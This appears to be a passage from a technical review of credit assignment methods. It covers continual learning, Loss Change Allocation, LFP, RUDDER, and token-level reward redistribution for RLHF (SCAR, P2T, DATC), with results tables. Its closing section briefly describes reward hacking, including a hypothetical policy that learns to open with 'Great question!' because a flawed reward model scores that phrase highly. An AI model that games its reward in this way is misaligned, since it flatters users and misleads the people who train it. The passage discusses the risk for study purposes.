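Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested SI on a much longer sequence in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (September 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with about 4 billion weights, on 100 sets of questions and answers, one after another. At the end they asked all the questions again, in the same words. One dataset paired random strings of characters, another had invented facts, and the third had real questions that the model could not answer before training.

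They trained the model with LoRA, which freezes each large weight matrix and adds to it the product of two small trainable matrices. In the merged version, the program permanently adds this product to the large matrix after each task and starts the next task with two new small matrices. Some runs also used replay, in which the model generates text resembling the earlier tasks and trains on it alongside the new task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after all 100 tasks, averaged over three runs.

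| Training | Random strings | Invented facts | Real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| SI | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| A version of EWC | 1.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Replay | 4.2 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Replay and merging | 16.6 | 32.4 | 48.2 |
| Replay, merging and SI | 15.7 | 41.2 | 54.8 |

With SI alone, the model answered at least 95% of the questions correctly just after training on them, but later forgot almost all of the answers. SI was more useful when added to other methods. Averaged over all combinations of the other methods, it raised the final score by 5.8 points on the invented facts and 6.3 on the real questions, but had no clear effect on the random strings.

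Merging also conflicts with SI in principle. SI attaches an importance and a target value to each entry of the small matrices. After a merge, the program applies both to the entry in the same position of the new matrices, though that entry may affect the model differently. On the random strings, SI and merging together did worse than their separate effects would suggest, and Zhang and colleagues consider this mismatch a possible cause. The other two datasets showed no such conflict. Each batch had only eight examples and supplied both the slope and the update, so noise probably dominated these importance scores too.

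### Loss Change Allocation

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) divide the change in loss among the weights to observe training. Their method, Loss Change Allocation (*LCA*), also multiplies slopes by changes in weights, but computes the slopes on the entire training set, which removes the batch noise.

A second error comes from the size of the steps. Suppose that the loss is w² and an update moves w from 1 to −1. The loss is 1 before and after the update, but multiplying the starting slope of 2 by the change in w of −2 gives −4, which wrongly indicates a large improvement. To reduce this error, Lan and colleagues also take the slope at the middle and the end of each step, and average the three with weights of 1, 4 and 1. In the example, the slopes are 2, 0 and −2, so the average is 0 and the credit correctly matches the unchanged loss. If the total for an update is still off by 0.001 or more,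 the program divides the step further.

In real networks, using only the slope at the start of each step overestimated the total fall in loss by between 75% and 4,250%, depending on the network and training algorithm. With the correction, the error was below 0.3% in every case. SI uses the uncorrected sum, so its scores contain this error as well as the noise.

A weight "helps" at an update if its share lowers the loss and "hurts" if its share raises it. The table shows the percentage of weights that helped, averaged over all updates and excluding weights with no effect. SGD here includes momentum, so each update also uses gradients from earlier steps.

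| Network | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 57.8 | 55.8 |
| LeNet, digits | 54.0 | 51.8 |
| ResNet-20, small photographs | 50.7 | 50.3 |
| AllCNN, small photographs | 51.1 | 50.2 |

At a typical update, the movements of nearly half of the weights increased the loss, even while the total loss was falling quickly. The weights that hurt varied between updates, and most weights helped about half of the time. One reason weights sometimes hurt is that they swing back and forth. In the ResNet trained with SGD, a weight reversed direction about once every seven updates.

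Adding up the shares within each layer showed that, in ten runs of this ResNet, the first and last layers surprisingly raised the loss over the whole of training, while all the others lowered it. Freezing the first layer at its random starting values stopped it from raising the loss, but the other layers then lowered the loss less, and the network was no better. Freezing the last layer lowered the loss on both training and test data.

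Noise alone cannot explain why a layer would move in the wrong direction on average. Lan and colleagues suggest that the last layer reacts too late to changes in the others. With their usual momentum setting, an update uses information that is on average nine steps old. As they shortened this delay one step at a time for the last layer only, that layer gradually went from hurting to helping, but the neighbouring layers helped less and eventually began to hurt. A layer's total therefore depends on how the rest of the network moves, and is not a fixed measure of its usefulness. The pattern isn't universal, since every layer helped in both digit networks trained with SGD and in AllCNN trained with Adam.

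Loss Change Allocation measures a training run without changing it, and the researchers themselves decided to freeze a layer in a later run. SI's scores are used during training, where they automatically change the loss on the next task. Loss Change Allocation has to be accurate, so Lan and colleagues compute gradients over the whole training set at every update, which limits them to small and medium-sized networks. SI's scores have to be quick to compute, but they can be badly wrong about the fall in loss and still protect the network. Benzing suggests that gradients from a second batch could make Loss Change Allocation practical for larger models. They would remove the bias from noise, but not the error from large steps.

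### Updating weights from relevance

SI and Loss Change Allocation both divide up the effect of updates that come from gradients. *Layer-wise Feedback Propagation* (LFP; Weber, Berend and colleagues, 2023) instead uses credit to compute the updates. LFP gives the network's output a reward and passes it backwards by the proportional rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), so that each connection receives a share as feedback. It then strengthens connections with positive feedback and weakens those with negative feedback.

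Suppose two connections added 3 and −1 to a unit's sum, for a total of 2, and the unit's reward is 1. The connections get rewards of 1.5 and −0.5. LFP strengthens the first and weakens the second, and both changes raise the sum. With a unit reward of −1, LFP does the opposite.

LFP doesn't require a slope, so it can train networks for which backpropagation has no useful signal. In a spiking neural network, a unit sends a pulse when its sum passes a threshold and otherwise sends nothing. The slope of this step is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist, so gradient methods usually replace the step with a smooth approximation. A later version of the work, *Efficient and Flexible Neural Network Training through Layer-wise Feedback Propagation* (2025), reports training spiking networks without this approximation. It also gives theoretical and experimental evidence that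 LFP converges, using an amount of computation comparable to gradient descent. The updates are sparse, and the paper also uses LFP to prune networks.

The case for LFP is weaker for networks that gradients can train well. Ancona and colleagues proved that the basic LRP rule gives the same scores as gradient × input in a ReLU network. So if the network has one output, each connection's feedback is its weight times the gradient for that weight, times a factor shared by all connections. Small weights therefore get little feedback, and a weight of exactly zero gets none, even if increasing it would improve the output. This may help make the network sparse, but it also makes a lost connection hard to recover.

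The proportional rule can also produce very large feedback when contributions nearly cancel. If two connections add 3 and −2.99, the sum is 0.01, and a reward of 1 turns into feedback of 300 and −299. LRP programs commonly add a small number to the denominator to prevent this, as *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) describes. Such values could damage the weights during training, whereas in an explanation they spoil only one map. LFP also inherits LRP's implicit reference of zero, so a connection from a unit that always outputs 5 can be rewarded for a contribution that a bias could make equally well.

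## Spreading a delayed reward over steps and tokens

In reinforcement learning, a program often receives one reward after many actions. In the Atari game Bowling, for example, a turn lasts more than 200 frames and the points arrive only at the end, although the result depends on a few moves that steer the ball. Temporal-difference learning, a common approach, passes information about the reward back one step at a time, and the number of updates it needs can grow exponentially with the delay. The Monte Carlo approach credits an action with the average total reward of the episodes (complete runs) in which it occurred, so the estimate also includes noise from everything else that happened in those episodes.

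Suppose a network reads the record of an episode and predicts its return, which is the total reward. An attribution method that satisfies completeness can divide this prediction among the steps, with shares that add up to the predicted return minus the reference output. The training program can then give each step its share as a reward. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced this idea as reward redistribution.

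### RUDDER

The paper considers three ways to compute the shares: Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, and differences between successive predictions. All its experiments use the differences. A network predicts the return after every step, and step t receives

rₜ = ĝₜ − ĝₜ₋₁

where ĝₜ is the prediction after step t. Here is an invented episode with a return of 10, counting the prediction before the first step as 0:

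| Event | Predicted return | Reward paid |
|---|---|---|
| Player enters the cave | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the key | 8 | 6 |
| Walks to the chest | 8 | 0 |
| Opens the chest | 9 | 1 |
| Correction at the end | – | 1 |

The intermediate predictions cancel, so the shares add up to the last prediction, 9. The correction adds the prediction error of 1, which brings the total to 10. Each step's reference is the same episode cut off just before that step. This method uses only the order in which the steps happened, while the Shapley value averages over all orders.

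Arjona-Medina and colleagues preferred differences because the other two methods use the whole episode to score each step. An early step's share then depends on later events, and with Integrated Gradients the new rewards can vary even more than the original ones. Integrated Gradients also doesn't assign the reference output to any step, so the researchers would split it equally among them.

All three methods can fail to credit the moves that earned the points if the final screen shows the score, because a network can then predict the return from that screen alone. For the Atari games, the researchers therefore gave the network the change between consecutive frames along with the current frame. They used an LSTM, whose memory tends to stay the same when nothing important happens. Then the prediction doesn't change either, and the step gets no reward.

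One of their artificial tasks had 20 moves, of which only the first two mattered. Going up and then right lost 50 points immediately but earned 150 at the end, while any other start earned 50. RUDDER learned the better start exponentially faster than the other methods as the delay grew. The researchers also added RUDDER to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested it on 52 Atari games. The combination learned faster than PPO alone on 32 games and had higher final scores on 29. The table shows final scores, averaged over three runs.

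| Game | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56.3 | 192 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 |
| Q*bert | 28,763 | 16,631 |

The researchers chose the first four games because their rewards were delayed. In Hero, prediction errors produced rewards for steps that had earned nothing, and in Q*bert the network overfitted to the first levels. Both losses occurred even though the program relied more on the original reward when the return predictions were poor.

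### Why the best policy stays the same

A policy is the rule by which a program chooses its actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. If redistribution leaves the total reward of every episode unchanged, it also leaves every policy's expected return unchanged:

E[r₁ + … + r_T] = E[original return]

The policies therefore keep their ranking, as Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved. Their theorem applies if redistribution changes only the rewards, not how the environment responds to actions, and if each episode's new rewards add up to the original total, at least on average. RUDDER's final correction makes the totals match even if the predictions are bad.

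The argument also holds only if rewards count equally whenever they arrive. Many algorithms discount them, for example by 1% per step of delay. Suppose policy A earns 10 and policy B earns 9, both at step 100, so A is better. If the attribution leaves A's reward at step 100 but moves B's to step 1, their discounted values become about 3.7 and 8.9, so B looks better. RUDDER's experiments used no discount.

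Even dividing the return at random would preserve the best policy, so the theorem is no evidence that a method credits the right steps. It also doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy. Training takes a limited number of noisy updates and can settle on a policy that is good but not the best. How the reward is divided affects both the noise and the policy that training reaches.

### Shapley shares of a reward model's score

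Language models have a similar problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each token is an action, but the reward model usually scores only the finished response. The reward model is a separate network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, divide this score by the Shapley value. They split the response into segments, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences. The value v(S) of a set of segments S is the reward model's score for the response with blanks in place of all the other segments. If φᵢ is the Shapley value of segment i and r is the score of the full response, then

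- the last token of segment i receives α·φᵢ;
- the last token of the response also receives (1 − α)·r.

The researchers set α to 0.8 or 1, and every token also gets the usual penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The paper sets the value of a completely blank response to 0, whatever the reward model would score it, so that the Shapley values add up to r. The total before the penalty is therefore r for any α. This splits the blank response's score equally among the segments, much as RUDDER's version of Integrated Gradients does with the reference output.

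Scoring every combination of N segments would take 2ᴺ scores. SCAR reduces this to about N² by grouping the segments and treating each group other than the segment's own as a single block. Longer segments also reduce computation. On summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours when the segments were tokens and 7 when they were phrases.

The table shows the average reward-model score on test prompts over five runs.

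| Task | Model | One final reward | Equal shares | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 small | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Pythia-1B | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Helpful answers | OpenLLaMA-7B | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

On film reviews, giving every token an equal share of the reward worked better than giving it all at the end, so part of SCAR's gain there may come from giving the reward earlier rather than from dividing it well. The scores also come from the same reward models used to train the policies. When other language models judged the outputs, SCAR's summaries beat those from ordinary training 61.2% of the time, and its answers did so 56.3% of the time. These are improvements, but smaller than the reward-model score for summaries suggests.

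SCAR includes a theorem that its rewards preserve the best policy. The proof shows that these rewards add up to the original reward, which is enough without discounting. But PPO normally credits a token only with the rewards that follow it, which assumes that a token cannot change earlier rewards. Shapley shares violate this assumption because an early segment's share depends on what comes later.

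For example, suppose a good first word is followed by either x or y. The response scores 1 if it contains both the first word and x, and 0.6 if it contains y, with or without the first word. The better choice is x, but its Shapley value is only ½ because the first word gets the other half, while y gets the full 0.6. An algorithm that counts only later rewards would therefore choose y. Differences between successive predictions avoid this problem because each depends only on what has happened so far.

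Cao and colleagues acknowledge that SCAR needs a reward model that can score partial text meaningfully, which rules out programs that only check the final answer to a maths problem. Their co-author Zhang (2025) criticises earlier methods in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* because partial responses lie outside the reward model's training data and get inaccurate scores. He presents SCAR as the solution because it assigns credit within a full response. But all except one of the 2ᴺ texts used to compute an exact Shapley value contain blanks, so SCAR seems open to the same criticism.

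### Tuning the shares

In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) treat attributions as noisy evidence and use experiments to decide how much to trust them. In their example, a reward model gives the sentence "I like apples" a score of 2.1. Scoring the sentence with each combination of words masked gives Shapley values of 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17 for the three words.

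Their method uses a softmax to turn such scores into shares s₁, …, s_T. Token t receives w₁·sₜ·r, and the last token also receives w₂·r, where w₁ + w₂ = 1. In the example, with w₁ = 1, the rewards would be 0.45, 0.60 and 1.05. The softmax evens out the rewards and removes the signs, so a word that lowered the score would still get a positive reward whenever the total was positive.

The researchers chose the weights with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to pick each new setting to try. They ran 25 trials, each on 80 training examples, then trained with the best weights. Some versions combine Shapley scores with those from LIME or with the reward model's attention weights. The table shows reward-model scores and win rates against the starting model, judged by GPT-4 Turbo. The helpfulness experiments used a model with 7 billion parameters, and the UltraFeedback experiments used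 one with 3 billion.

| Training | Helpfulness: score | Win rate | UltraFeedback: score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One final reward | 5.94 | 48.70% | 4.35 | 57.64% |
| Shapley, untuned | 5.91 | 53.95% | 4.46 | 53.81% |
| Shapley, tuned | 5.99 | 55.75% | 4.37 | 60.82% |
| Shapley and LIME, tuned | 6.58 | 56.28% | 4.51 | 64.82% |
| Shapley, LIME and attention, tuned | 5.74 | 51.00% | 4.44 | 59.64% |

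Adding attention weights to the best combination made it worse on both datasets. Ideal tuning would have given an unhelpful source a weight of zero, so 25 trials were probably too few to tune this many weights.

### A padding token and one gradient

Scoring many masked copies of every response is slow. The process-to-token method, P2T, from Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, estimates the effect of every token with a single forward and backward pass. It starts from a process reward model, which scores each step of a written solution, and takes the padding token as its reference. If eᵢ is the embedding of token i, e_pad that of the padding token and R the step's score, the estimated effect of the token is

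Iᵢ = (eᵢ − e_pad) · ∇R

This first-order estimate approximates how much the score would fall if the padding token replaced token i. The reward for that token is then

rᵢ = R + η · R · |Iᵢ| / Σⱼ |Iⱼ|

where the sum runs over the tokens of the same step and η is usually 0.5. For a step with n tokens, the rewards add up to (n + η)·R instead of R. P2T also adds them to a reward for the correct final answer. The policy-invariance theorem therefore does not cover this method, which changes the goal of training as well as the timing of the reward.

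Wu and colleagues combined P2T with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Ordinary GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in the response. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on seven sets of maths problems.

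| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with P2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3 | 48.0 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.8 | 26.4 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.8 | 50.4 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking mode | 63.3 | 66.7 | 69.2 |

Part of the gain comes from the additional reward model. With the first model in the table, giving every token its step's score raised the average from 48.0 to 50.6, and adding the token weights raised it to 53.8. The second gain is surprisingly large given how little the weights change the rewards. In a step of 50 tokens, a token with an average share of the influence receives 1.01·R, and one with 20% of the influence receives 1.1·R.

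The choice of reference could cancel the gain from the token weights:

| Reference | Average correct |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8% |
| Average embedding | 52.5% |
| All-zero embedding | 51.4% |
| Token that ends a response | 50.3% |

Training with the last of these did slightly worse than training with no token weights. Wu and colleagues suggest that inserting this token adds evidence instead of removing it, because the token signals a finished response, which is what the process reward model evaluates. They think the padding token works better because it appeared in the model's earlier training but almost never appears inside a solution.

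P2T also ignores the sign of Iᵢ. In a good step, a token that lowered the score gets the same bonus as one that raised it by the same amount. A version that used the signs averaged 52.6%. This result makes it harder to interpret the weights as credit. They may work mainly by marking the tokens the score is most sensitive to.

*Grad2Reward* (2026) applies a similar calculation to a language model that acts as a judge. It multiplies each token's embedding by the gradient of the log probability of the judge's decision, then uses a softmax to turn the results into shares of the reward. Like gradient × input, it has an implicit reference of zero.

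### Weighting updates instead of dividing rewards

A token can matter a great deal to the score and still offer little to learn, for instance if the policy already chooses it almost every time. Direction-aware token credit assignment (DATC), from Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, therefore asks how much the score would change if training made the chosen token more likely. It has four steps:

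1. Compute the gradient ∇R of the reward model's score with respect to the embedding at each position.
2. For every token b that the policy could have written there, estimate its gain over the policy's average choice, C(b) = ∇R · (W_b − Σ_c p(c)W_c). W_b is the embedding of b, and p(c) is the probability that the policy gives to token c.
3. Combine these into the credit for the chosen token a, d = [p(a)C(a) − Σ_b p(b)²C(b)] / σ, where σ is the scale that GRPO uses to standardise rewards.
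4. Multiply the response's advantage A by the weight w = T · softmax(A·d/τ), where T is the number of tokens, the softmax runs over all positions and τ controls how concentrated the weights are.

Suppose there are only two tokens, the chosen one would score 1 point more than the other, and σ is 1. The credit is 0.25 if the policy gives each token a probability of 0.5, but 0.018 if it gives the chosen token a probability of 0.9. P2T's estimate would be the same in both cases.

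Step 2 of DATC subtracts the policy's average embedding, which works much like a reference that changes at every position. However, DATC does not compare the response with a reference input, and its credits do not add up to a difference between two outputs. Its weights average 1 over a response, so it redistributes the strength of learning while keeping the sign and average size of the advantage.

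Hu and colleagues compared DATC with GRPO in four settings. The table gives percentage win rates on two sets of general instructions. The DATC figures are averages of three runs.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval: GRPO | DATC | Arena-Hard: GRPO | DATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 37.39 | 49.57 | 28.49 | 39.31 |
| Qwen3-14B-Instruct | 72.80 | 73.66 | 73.60 | 74.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 9.73 | 12.58 | 2.83 | 5.10 |
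| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.61 | 27.08 | 8.41 | 9.35 |

DATC was better in all four, for 6% to 9% more GPU time. For Qwen3-14B-Instruct, however, the gains are smaller than the standard deviation between runs. With Qwen3-14B-Base, the researchers also tested other ways of assigning credit:

| Method | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.39 | 28.49 |
| P2T | 36.40 | 29.68 |
| RED | 13.21 | 22.30 |
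| DATC | 49.57 | 39.31 |
| DATC with shuffled weights | 32.62 | 26.99 |

Shuffling the weights among the tokens of each response made the results worse than using no weights, so it matters which token gets which weight. P2T did about as well as GRPO here, but this test did not use maths problems, on which P2T had done well with a process reward model.

RED rewards each token by how much it changes the reward model's score for the text so far. RUDDER's experiments also used this variant, but RED did far worse than GRPO. This may be because RUDDER trained its network to predict the return at every step, whereas an ordinary reward model learns from finished responses, as Zhang points out.

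*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes VinePPO, which measures a token's effect without attribution. It stops at a point in a response, lets the policy finish it K times, and averages the rewards to estimate how promising the text is so far. VinePPO improved on ordinary PPO on two sets of maths problems, but generating the continuations takes much more computation than one backward pass.

### When the reward model is wrong

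Redistribution preserves the best policy under the reward model, whether or not people would agree with it. Suppose a reward model wrongly adds 2 points whenever a response opens with "Great question!". With one final reward, every token in the response gets the same credit, and the phrase's effect shows only across many responses. A good attribution method would assign the 2 points to the phrase immediately, so the policy could learn the trick sooner, and a developer who reads each token's share of the reward could also spot it sooner.

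Zhang warns that poorly designed dense rewards can lead to reward hacking, where a program earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. Koo and colleagues' experiments give mixed evidence. On the helpfulness data, untuned Shapley shares gave almost the same reward-model score as a single final reward and a win rate 5 points higher, which the researchers take as a sign of less overfitting to the reward model. On UltraFeedback, the same shares raised the score but lowered the win rate by 4 points.

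DATC's results for Qwen3-14B-Instruct also show why the training score is not enough on its own. The reward model's score rose from 13.75 to 14.43, a gain many times the standard deviation between runs, but the improvement in win rates was within the noise.

P2T's results similarly depend on the reward model. With the same policy and training data, it averaged 53.8%, 52.4% and 50.0% on the maths problems with three different process reward models. If training becomes unstable, Wu and colleagues advise first checking that the process reward model judges individual steps reliably on the problems being used.
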